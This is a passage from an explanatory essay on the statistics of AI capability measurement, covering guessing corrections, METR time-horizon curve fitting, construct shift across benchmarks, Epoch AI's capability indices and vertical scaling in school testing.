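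The best models can also score at the floor of a test. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reports. This result can't show which model came closest to a useful design.

### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score that a test taker gets by guessing. The three-parameter model, which the statistician Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, adds a guessing rate, c, to the two-parameter formula:

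P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With four options, c is usually set near 0.25. Even a very weak test taker then succeeds 25% of the time, and one whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. To estimate what share of the answers a test taker knew, a tester can work backwards from p, the share of correct answers:

corrected score = (p − c) / (1 − c).

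GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions with four options each. If a model answers 30% of them correctly, its corrected score is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 6.7%. The standard error of the raw score is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 198), or 3.3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.75 raises it to 4.3 points, so the 95% interval for the corrected score runs from about −2% to 15%. The model may know some of the answers, but a model that only guessed would do at least this well about 7% of the time.

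The correction removes the average effect of guessing but can't recover the information lost to guessing. If an item has a slope of 1, a guessing rate of 25% leaves about an eighth of the information it would otherwise give for a test taker three units below its difficulty, and 60% for a test taker at its difficulty.

Leaving out the correction for guessing makes weak models look too strong. A program that guesses at random scores 25% on every four-option test, which is a log-odds of −1.1. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 1, the two-parameter formula would give that program an ability of 0.9, close to the 1.01 that Ho and colleagues estimated for GPT-3. On a benchmark with difficulty 4 and the same slope, the formula would give it an ability of 2.9, above GPT-5.

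### What models do when they don't know

The correction treats every answer as either known or a random guess, but Zheng and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) that many models prefer particular answer letters. Suppose a model knows nothing and always picks A. If A is the right answer to 60 of the 198 questions, it scores 30%, and if A is right only 40 times, it scores 20%. Repeating the test gives the same score, which makes the result look reliable without making it more accurate. Shuffling the options before each run solves this.

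A weak model may also know enough to rule out one option. If it then guesses among the other three, it scores 33% and has a corrected score of 11%, even though it never knew an answer. Tempting wrong options can instead lower a model's score to well below 25%. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answer wrongly, they often pick the same wrong option. Wrong options also tempt pupils, and psychometricians' fitted values of c for four-option items are often below 0.25. Estimating c requires many test takers whose ability is far below the item's difficulty, and AI datasets contain few of them.

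Refusals and badly formatted answers lower the floor further. A model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest should score 40% on four-choice questions. If a quarter of its replies are unreadable and count as wrong, its score falls to 30%, and the correction for guessing then gives 6.7% instead of 20%. This mostly affects older models, which often continue the text instead of choosing a letter. Reporting unreadable answers and refusals separately would at least show how much they lower a score.

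### Benchmarks that are too hard for every model

Low scores also make a benchmark's difficulty hard to estimate. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale. If it scores 2% on a new benchmark, the difficulty estimate depends on the benchmark's slope.

| Slope | Difficulty implied by GPT-5's 2% | Predicted score for o3 | Predicted score for a model at 3.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 1.7% | 5% |
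| 2 | 4.6 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.2% | 53% |

Each of the three predictions for o3 is less than one solved problem out of 48, so o3's score can't show which slope is right. But the three slopes give very different predictions for the next generation of models.

Ho and colleagues placed the hardest benchmarks, such as FrontierMath Tier 4, far above the best models of 2025. They thought these difficulty estimates were probably somewhat too high, because few models had done well on the newest benchmarks and most scores lay on the flat part of the curve. One likely cause is that when the data barely constrain a benchmark's slope, a fit that favours ordinary slopes gives a steep benchmark too low a slope and therefore too high a difficulty. The way people write hard benchmarks can add to the error. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, excluded questions that leading models could already answer,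 which lowered those models' scores on the remaining questions.

Later results on Tier 4 suggest that models can quickly start to do well on such a benchmark. If the best models had kept improving at Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year, the rise from o4-mini's 6.3% to GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% would imply a slope of about 8 and a difficulty of about 2.8, barely above GPT-5's ability. If progress had been three times as fast, the difficulty would still be only about 3.3. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI revised the test between the two results.

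### Which scores count in the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index includes a model only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI doesn't define the normalization in its methodology, but the usual method for multiple-choice tests is to correct for guessing.

With that correction, a model must score between 32.5% and 92.5% on a four-option test for the result to count towards the required four. A model with raw scores of 27%, 29%, 31% and 33% on four such tests has corrected scores of 3%, 5%, 8% and 11%. Only the last counts, so the index would exclude this model even if it also had zeros on twenty harder benchmarks. The rule therefore mainly removes old and small models tested on benchmarks made for stronger ones. GPT-2 is an obvious candidate. A strong model would also fail the rule if nearly all its results came from saturated tests.

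The rule excludes models about which the data provide very little information, but it slightly favours lucky ones. On a 198-question test, a model with a true corrected score of 6% will score above 10% about 18% of the time, so weak models that just qualify are more likely to have been lucky than unlucky. Removing weak models also shortens the scale at the bottom, where the links to the years before 2023 are already thin.

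Clipping inflates average scores near the floor. A model that scores below chance has a negative corrected score, which clipping raises to 0.1%, while lucky scores above chance stay the same. On 198-question tests, a pure guesser would therefore average about 1.7% instead of zero.

As with perfect scores, the weight of a zero depends on the clipping limit. With a noise level of 10 percentage points, a zero clipped to 0.001 favours an expected score of 1% over one of 5% by about 9 to 1. With a limit of 0.0001, the ratio would be about 80 to 1. The ratio calculated directly from the probability of failing every problem is about 7 to 1 for a test of 48 problems, but only 1.5 to 1 for a test of 10. Epoch's limit of 0.001 is therefore reasonable for a test the size of Tier 4, but it gives a zero on a very short test too much weight unless the fitted noise level for that benchmark is higher.

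### Sudden leaps and all-or-nothing scoring

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that small language models scored near zero or near chance on some tasks, but that scores rose sharply once models passed a certain size. They called these abilities "emergent". The 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. For example, a ten-step answer might count as correct only if the model gets every step right.

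| Success on each step | Success on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves a great deal between the first and second rows, but its score hardly changes. A smaller improvement, from 90% to 99% success on each step, raises the score from 35% to 90%.

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined arithmetic results from the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many characters or word fragments of an answer were wrong, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. With larger test sets, small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they looked at in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, one giving credit only for an exact match and the other only for choosing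 the right option.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many leaps, but probably not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues measured progress by how well models predicted text in training. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until prediction improved past a certain point, even with smooth measures such as the probability of the right answer.

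An item response model can account for much of the effect. If each step has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the ten-step answer behaves much like a single item with a difficulty of 2.6 and a slope of about 1.35. An AI model's score can then jump while its estimated capability rises steadily. This requires enough mid-range scores to estimate the item's difficulty and slope.

### Getting more information from weak models

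The simplest remedy is to add easier items from the same field. In the two-parameter model, an item that a model gets right half the time gives about 13 times as much information as an item of the same slope that it gets right 2% of the time. METR's 66 single-step tasks served this purpose for models from before 2023. But the easier items have to draw on the same skills, or they will measure something else at the bottom of the scale.

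Partial credit helps distinguish models on long tasks. If one model completes nine steps of a ten-step problem and another completes only one, pass/fail scoring gives both the same result, while scoring each step separates them. But somebody has to decide how many points each step gets, and a model that often completes most of the steps may still be unable to finish. METR's machine learning research problems already have graded scores that METR could use this way.

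Testers can also run a weak model many times on problems with checkable answers. A model with a 0.5% chance on each of 48 problems will most likely fail them all on the first attempt. With 100 attempts at each, it should succeed about 24 times, enough to estimate its average success rate to within roughly a fifth of the true value. Hu and colleagues used this idea in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), sampling answers until one passed, and found measurable improvement where ordinary scores had shown none. Repetition doesn't help much with multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses will also pick the right option often.

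For those questions, the probability that a model assigns to the right option is more informative. Suppose this probability rises from 20% to 30%, while a wrong option stays at 35%. If the test counts the most probable option as the model's answer, the model gets no credit either time, although it has improved. Anyone can read these probabilities from a model with downloadable weights, but many commercial services don't provide them. They are also hard to interpret when a model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning has often already determined which option the model will name.

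### Failures on easy tasks

Faulty questions can hold down scores near the top of a test. If all 19 problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed in FrontierMath Tier 4 had been impossible to solve as written, no model could have scored above 60% on the original version. Some statistical models therefore include an upper limit as well as a guessing rate, but that limit is hard to estimate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* fitted a curve with an upper limit to average success rates on METR's tasks. The estimated limit was 70% when the shortest tasks were left out and slightly above 100%, which is impossible, when they were included.

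Strong models also sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and these failures can raise a model's estimated 50% time horizon. METR tested this by counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this change improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

This happens because METR's fit penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a curve predicts 99.9% success on a set of tasks and the model succeeds on 90%, the penalty is as large as if the curve had predicted 50%. The best-fitting curve is therefore shallower, so it predicts more failures on easy tasks. The shallower curve lengthens the 50% horizon, as it did with the regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026.

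The table compares two curves that approximately match METR's results, one with a slope of 0.6 for the actual data and one with a slope of 0.95 for the changed data.

| Task length | Predicted success, actual data | Predicted success, easy failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |
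| 100 hours | 22% | 9% |

The curves almost agree at eight hours and differ most at 30 hours and beyond. Results on tasks that long would show which curve is more accurate, but the 1.1 suite has none longer than 30 hours. Weaker models fail many tasks well short of that limit, and those failures constrain the right side of the curve. METR found a substantial drop only for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model it had measured at the time.

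Failures on longer tasks can also make a model's estimated horizon too short. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed every task of two to four hours, and fitting the curve to those failures lowered the horizon. There were only six such tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have held back on training in that field for safety reasons.

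### Alternative success curves

METR tried several other ways of fitting the results. One gives all models the same slope, so that a few odd failures can't flatten one model's curve. Another multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, to allow for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task. METR also tried curves with thicker tails, such as the Cauchy curve, whose tails are very thick. Five units from the midpoint, it predicts 94% success, whereas the usual logistic curve predicts 99.3%. Another option, the Weibull curve, comes from the study of survival times and treats failure on a task like a death that becomes more likely as time passes.

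For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply approximately these horizons:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Logistic, common slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Weibull | 11 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |

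The 99.5% cap changes the 50% horizon much less than removing the easy failures did, which suggests that the model fails easy tasks more than once in 200 attempts. METR chose this cap after reading that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts, but it did not consider the exact value carefully.

The common slope predicted results on unseen task families best. The Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions performed about as well as one another, so the data give little reason to choose among those. Across all recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

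The standard fit treats a model's repeated attempts at a task as independent, but a model that misreads an instruction will often misread it every time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, whereas the actual figure was 83%. Six failures on one easy task should therefore count for less than failures on six different tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's model allows for this, as does one of METR's alternatives.

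The choice of curve matters much less for the overall trend, because a change of a third in one model's horizon is small compared with growth from seconds to hours. A METR employee replied to the forum post with a deliberately crude curve that also gave exponential growth, though with much wider error bars.

### The upper limit of METR's scale

METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the 1.1 suite on May 8, 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had already solved most of the longest tasks. By Cotra's count, it solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and 4 reliably.

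The suite has so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. METR has published 34 of the suite's tasks, and when these were left out, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from the machine learning research problems, and the suite has only five of them. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores on these problems were genuine.

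The new suite, TH2, appears to have raised the limit. The figure Faisal gives for GPT-6 Astra, a working week of about 40 hours, is two and a half times the old limit. It is less clear how much further TH2 can measure, and the full title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues ends with "and are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks may not be enough to keep extending the scale. Cotra points out that people can usually split a month of software work into parts and do them in parallel, so a month-long task may test planning and coordination more than the ability to do one very long piece of work.

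## When the tests stop measuring the same skills

A third-grade mathematics test is mostly arithmetic, and an eighth-grade test is largely algebra. This change in the skills being tested, called construct shift, can distort measured growth even when every question works properly.

Suppose a pupil's arithmetic improves by 1 unit in a year and her algebra by 0.2. Her measured growth depends on how much weight the test gives each skill.

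| Test | Weight of arithmetic | Weight of algebra | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower grades | 90% | 10% | 0.92 |
| Middle grades | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Upper grades | 20% | 80% | 0.36 |

If she made the same gains every year while moving up through these tests, her measured growth would fall by more than half.

Two pupils can also reach the same score in different ways. Yen notes in *Vertical Scaling and No Child Left Behind* that publishers warn users about this. A younger child with a high score probably thinks about the content differently from an older child with the same score.

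### The folding ruler

Yen compares a vertical scale to her father's folding ruler, which had one-foot lengths joined by hinges. The ruler curved when she held it out by one end, and one of the looser hinges bent sharply when she tilted it too far. Each length represents the test for one level, and its direction represents the mix of skills tested. The hinges are tight where neighbouring tests have similar content and loose where the content changes abruptly. Even if each test measures well, adding up the lengths doesn't measure growth in either arithmetic or algebra.

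When children who are new to English take tests of the language, their listening and speaking improve fast in the early grades and then level off, while their reading and writing keep improving. The lowest test level can cover everything from letters to paragraphs, and children at that level gain far more units than children at higher levels. A single English score would therefore mostly measure listening and speaking at the bottom of the scale and reading and writing at the top.

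One remedy, which Yen attributes to Patz and Yao, is to estimate several abilities and make the score a weighted average of them, with different weights at each level. The weights show how the mix of abilities changes from grade to grade. Yen doubted that schools would want such results, because teachers have little use for a dimension they can't relate to the state's curriculum standards.

*Using a Projection IRT Method for Vertical Scaling* (Strachan, Cho and colleagues, 2021) studies a different remedy, projection, with simulations and a reading test for grades 6 to 9. Projection starts from a model with several skills but reports only the main one. For each item, it calculates the chance that a pupil at a given level of the main skill answers correctly, averaged over the levels of the other skills that pupils at that level tend to have.

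Take a reading item that draws equally on comprehension, θ₁, and subject vocabulary, θ₂:

log-odds = θ₁ + θ₂ − d,

where d sets the item's difficulty. If comprehension grows by 0.3 between two grades and vocabulary by 0.9, the log-odds rise by 1.2. An ordinary one-skill model would count all 1.2 as growth in reading. If other items draw on the two skills in different proportions, the model with two skills can separate them, and the projected scale shows growth of 0.3.

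The correction works only if the tests at both ends include enough of the main skill, and someone has to decide which skill that is. A school system can use its curriculum to decide, but AI developers have no agreed curriculum.

### From quizzes to long projects

AI benchmarks have changed at least as much as school mathematics does between grades 3 and 8. Ho and colleagues list ten benchmarks from 2016 to 2019, all made up of short questions or puzzles, such as completing a passage, answering trivia or picking the sensible way to do a household task. In the 22 benchmarks they list from 2024 and 2025, the tasks include repairing software, operating a desktop computer, breaking into computer systems, running a factory in a video game and solving research-level mathematics problems.

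The skills tested also change in METR's time-horizon suite as tasks get longer, though it measures every task in minutes of human work. Its shortest tasks mainly test whether a model knows or recognizes something. An eight-hour task also requires the model to plan, keep track of what it has tried and recover from its own mistakes.

The test taker has changed as well. A child takes the grade 8 test much as she took the grade 3 test, perhaps with a calculator. In 2019, researchers tested a language model without reasoning or tools. A current result usually comes from a reasoning model, often inside a scaffold with tools. The tests and the test takers changed over the same years, so the data are unbalanced.

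| | Short questions, no tools | Long tasks with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Most early results | Almost no results |
| Reasoning model with a scaffold | Few results, most near the ceiling | Most recent results |

Comparing the top left and bottom right cells mixes the change in the tests with the change in the system. To separate them, a tester could run the same model on one benchmark with and without reasoning and tools. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the setup can matter.

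This affects how to interpret the faster progress since 2024. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that raised the best capability score after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, all focused on programming and mathematics, but none on the second version of WeirdML, where models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on that kind of setup. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the rate of progress.

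### General capability and "Claudiness"

Construct shift would do little harm if all benchmarks measured one underlying ability, and there is some evidence that they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between scores on pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model that ranks high in mathematics usually ranks high in programming too.

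In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains. He used benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores.

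The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30 among the twelve largest, so it works much like an average of all the benchmarks. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on office work and computer use, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, while GPT-5 scored lowest.

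The method may exaggerate the common factor. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Burnham filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. A model with a weakness on a benchmark it was never tested on would therefore get an ordinary score there. The analysis also includes no benchmark from before 2023, so it can't show whether the quizzes of 2019 measured the same general capability.

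Burnham offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on many kinds of tasks, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all, and the scores rise together. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

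The difference matters for a vertical scale. In the deep world, replacing quizzes with software projects would change how difficult the tests are but hardly change what they measure. In the contingent world, an index measures whichever skills its benchmarks cover, so growth on it partly reflects what benchmark makers chose to test that year.

### Separate indices for separate fields

Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low score on its general index even if the model is very capable in its own field. Epoch AI's indices for single fields, such as software and mathematics, can show these strengths.

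Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combines about fifteen benchmarks. It put the April 2026 version of Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Using fewer benchmarks makes these intervals wider.

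Limiting an index to one field does not guarantee that it measures a single skill either. The cybersecurity benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits known weaknesses in software. Finding unknown weaknesses is a different skill, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark that tested it from source code. Its other evidence suggested that earlier models were already good at this. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. The seven-month lead may not hold for cybersecurity in general, because the index barely covers finding unknown weaknesses.

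The index also mixes scoring rules. Most of its benchmarks use a model's average success rate on one attempt, but a few count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 10% under the first rule and 81% under the second with 16 attempts. The fitted difficulties can absorb much of this gap, but the benchmarks that allow repeated attempts still measure whether a model can succeed occasionally rather than how reliably it succeeds.

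### Four abilities instead of one

The four-axis version of Epoch's index keeps all the benchmarks together but gives each test taker four abilities. Its formula is

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))).

Here c is the benchmark's guessing rate and d sets its difficulty. Each slope a is the weight of one skill on that benchmark. A strong skill can make up for a weak one because the formula adds them. Each axis gets its name from the benchmarks that depend most purely on it.

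| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous chemistry and biology |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ |

The index also includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Using four numbers instead of one helps most with these groups, because people and AI models do well on different tasks. On a standard measure of how well a statistical model predicts scores left out of the fit, four numbers beat one by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33. That comparison includes the human groups, which one number fits especially badly, so the gain for AI models alone may be much smaller.

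Estimating the extra axes requires far more data than exist. The average test taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities, and 94% of the possible pairs of test taker and benchmark have no score. Even with the order of the human groups fixed, the fit settled on one set of axes only after it also included an expectation that each new release in a model family would improve on the last. Four of the ten final runs still placed the human groups differently on the agentic axis.

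Adding dimensions doesn't by itself repair a long scale, as the fourth axis shows. Its eight purest benchmarks have no results for any leading model released since mid-2024, and earlier leading models already scored around 90% on most of them. The positions of current models on this axis therefore come from the assumptions in the fit. The index separates old quizzes from new projects, but it has almost no data that measure weak and strong models on the same skill.

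### Eighteen scales of difficulty

ADeLe, short for Annotated-Demand-Levels, avoids this by describing the questions before looking at any answers. It uses 18 scales drawn from the psychology of human abilities, such as attention, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model rated how demanding each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks is on every scale. Human raters agreed well with its ratings on a subset of the questions.

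To find a model's ability on one scale, ADeLe selects the questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other. It fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results on those questions, and the ability is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. Unlike in the ECI, adding another model doesn't change existing scores, because the difficulties come from the ratings.

ADeLe's ratings also reveal construct shift, because researchers can compare the demands of a 2019 benchmark directly with those of a 2025 one, without relying on a model that took both. When ADeLe's developers did this kind of analysis on existing benchmarks, they found that many required skills outside their stated subject or too little of the skill they were named for.

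ADeLe's selection of questions can still attribute a failure to the wrong ability. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and 1 in natural sciences. It will probably fail a question that demands level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, because its natural science is too weak. ADeLe counts this as a failure in formal sciences and leaves the question out of the natural science estimate.

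The first version also leaves out the hardest tasks on current scales. No question is rated above 5, and all are in text, without tools. None of the 21 models with published profiles is a version of Claude. Eighteen scores describe a model much more fully than one does, but so far they cover quiz-style questions better than long software projects.

### Work that needs judgment

In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, models were weaker on work that takes judgment than on work that a program can check. They failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. This is probably because developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. That works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once, but less well for tasks like choosing a research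 direction, where success is vague or takes months to show.

METR had seen signs of this earlier in the year. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, though, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", a qualification that an index's headline number leaves out.

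Judgment probably matters more as tasks get longer. Checking whether someone has fixed a small fault is usually easy, but judging whether a month of research went in a sensible direction is much harder. A suite that contains only checkable tasks therefore resembles real work less as the tasks get longer. The longest horizons could be accurate for the tasks in the suite and still be poor predictors of performance on other work of the same length.

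Horizons also differ between fields where work is easy to check. In METR's 2025 comparison of several domains, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they grew at similar rates. A constant ratio is fairly harmless, because the choice of field then affects the level of the horizon but not its doubling time.

A growing ratio would be more serious. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This record covers only four months at one company, and the internal tasks may have changed. But if the gap keeps widening, the benchmark tasks and the company's real work measure different kinds of progress.

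A small test at Epoch AI also suggests that a high general score does not mean a model can do every kind of work well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee. This doesn't contradict those two models' higher scores, because the ECI ranks models against each other, not against an employee standard.

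### Training toward popular benchmarks

The skills a test measures can change even when its questions stay the same. A school that drills its pupils in the format of the state test may raise their scores more than it improves their mathematics. AI developers can do the same with a benchmark that customers and journalists watch. A later model's score then reflects more practice for that test than an earlier model's does.

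Suppose all benchmarks have a slope of 1 and count equally. If practice raises new models' log-odds by 0.5 on half of them, the index rises by about 0.25 units. Ho and colleagues' main estimate of progress is 0.55 units a year, so this rise would look like more than five months of general progress.

Ho and colleagues tested for such an effect by comparing benchmarks that developers had reported with benchmarks they had not. The two groups needed a common zero and unit, so the researchers included the same reference benchmark in both, then repeated the comparison with different reference benchmarks.

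The 0.12-unit advantage on the reported benchmarks equals about two and a half months of progress at the main rate. It was not statistically significant. The p-values, which give the share of random divisions with a difference at least as large, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22.

The test has other weaknesses besides its small size. A developer can train on a kind of question without reporting the benchmark, which would raise scores in both groups. The comparison also averages over models, so it can't show whether the gap widens from older to newer ones, as it would under construct shift. A constant advantage of 0.12 units for every model would not change the growth rate, but an advantage that rose from zero to 0.24 would increase it. Repeating the test separately for models from each year would distinguish these two cases, if there were enough scores.

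### What a common factor shows

The usual reply to worries about construct shift is that a single score works. Benchmarks correlate highly with one another, and Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone. If a score built from dozens of tests predicts a result that was not among them, it must capture something general.

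But much of that agreement could come from models improving over time. Suppose two skills are unrelated, except that developers improve both by 1 unit a year. Among models released on the same date, each skill varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The correlation between the skills then grows with the spread of the models' release dates.

| Models released over | Correlation between the two unrelated skills |
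|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.08 |
| 3 years | 0.43 |
| 5 years | 0.68 |

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, noting that models released years apart "differ on almost any task". This helps explain why benchmarks can correlate highly even when they rank current models differently. Whether one ability or many separate efforts produced the improvement hardly matters for ranking a 2026 model above a 2022 one, but it matters a good deal for measuring the gap between them, because each mix of benchmarks may give a different distance.

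School tests can have a strong common factor even when the construct they measure changes. Yen describes achievement tests as having very strong first factors, yet she compares their scale to a ruler that bends, because the skills that make up the factor change from one level to the next. Correlations within each part of the scale can't rule out such a change.

A more direct test is to estimate the benchmark weights separately for weak and strong models and check whether they match. Both groups would have to take the same benchmarks and score away from the floor and ceiling, which is possible only for models of similar ability, so researchers could compare neighbouring generations one pair at a time. They could also measure the distance between the same two models once with question-answering benchmarks and once with software tasks. Ho and colleagues refit their index after dropping benchmarks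 at random, and the estimated rate of progress barely changed, but a random selection keeps roughly the same mix of skills. Dropping whole categories would show how much the distance between models depends on that mix.

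## Stretched and compressed scales

Some vertical scales that psychometricians built with item response theory in the 1980s showed scale shrinkage, where the scores of the strongest and weakest pupils are closer together in an upper grade than in a lower one. Many scales also show score deceleration, where the average gain from one grade to the next gets smaller in higher grades. The two patterns can occur separately. For example, if yearly gains fall from 0.8 to 0.4 while the spread within each grade stays at 1, growth decelerates but the scale doesn't shrink.

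### Whether the spread really shrinks

On older scales, by contrast, children's scores spread out with age. Psychometricians had believed in this pattern since Binet's time, according to *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth* (Schulz and Nicewander, 1997). Much of the evidence came from grade-equivalent scores, which give the grade whose median pupil does equally well. On IRT scales built from the same or comparable data, the spread stayed constant or fell.

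Both pictures can describe the same pupils. Suppose a pupil is one unit above average on an IRT scale. In a lower grade, where the average rises by one unit a year, that pupil is a year ahead. In an upper grade, where the average rises by half a unit a year, a pupil with the same lead is two years ahead. Schulz and Nicewander assumed slowing growth and a constant spread on an IRT scale, then converted the scores to grade equivalents. The standard deviation of the grade equivalents rose from 0.68 in grade 1 to 2.0 in grade 12.

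A decrease in spread can also be real. Schulz and Nicewander looked at the heights of 160 boys, which are measured in a unit nobody disputes. The standard deviation rose from 3.4 cm at age 3 to 7.9 cm at age 14, then fell to 6.5 cm at 18 as late growers caught up. Reading might follow a similar course, since some children learn to read from their parents years before school teaches them, and the other children may catch up later.

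But the method can produce shrinkage too. In 1986 Yen reported that spread fell markedly across grades, and Schulz and Nicewander suspected that this was partly due to estimation problems. Camilli (1988), in *Scale Shrinkage and the Estimation of Latent Distribution Parameters*, concluded that shrinkage is predictable when a test's difficulty doesn't match the pupils' ability. A mismatch biases the estimates, makes them less precise and leaves some pupils with no estimate at all. For instance, a pupil with a perfect score gets no estimate, because a higher ability always fits the answers slightly better.

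The type of estimate also matters. A maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability that makes a pupil's answers most probable. A Bayesian estimate also uses the distribution of ability in the grade, which pulls each pupil's estimate toward the grade average, more strongly when the test is less precise. In the table, the true standard deviation is 1 in both grades, but the upper-grade test is less precise.

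| | Typical measurement error | Spread of maximum-likelihood estimates | Spread of Bayesian estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower grade | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Upper grade | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The spread hasn't changed, but one method shows it growing by a quarter and the other shows it shrinking by a fifth. Another explanation for shrinkage is that harder items often draw on more skills at once, so a statistical model that assumes a single ability fits them poorly. Simulated tests with such items produced shrinkage.

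### Eight scales from one set of answers

Colorado's reading tests show how much these choices matter. In *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations*, Briggs and Weeks (2009) built eight vertical scales from the same pupils' answers by combining three choices. They either held item slopes equal or let them vary. They linked the tests either by calibrating each one separately or by a hybrid method that calibrated two years of the same grade jointly. They estimated ability by either maximum likelihood or a Bayesian method.

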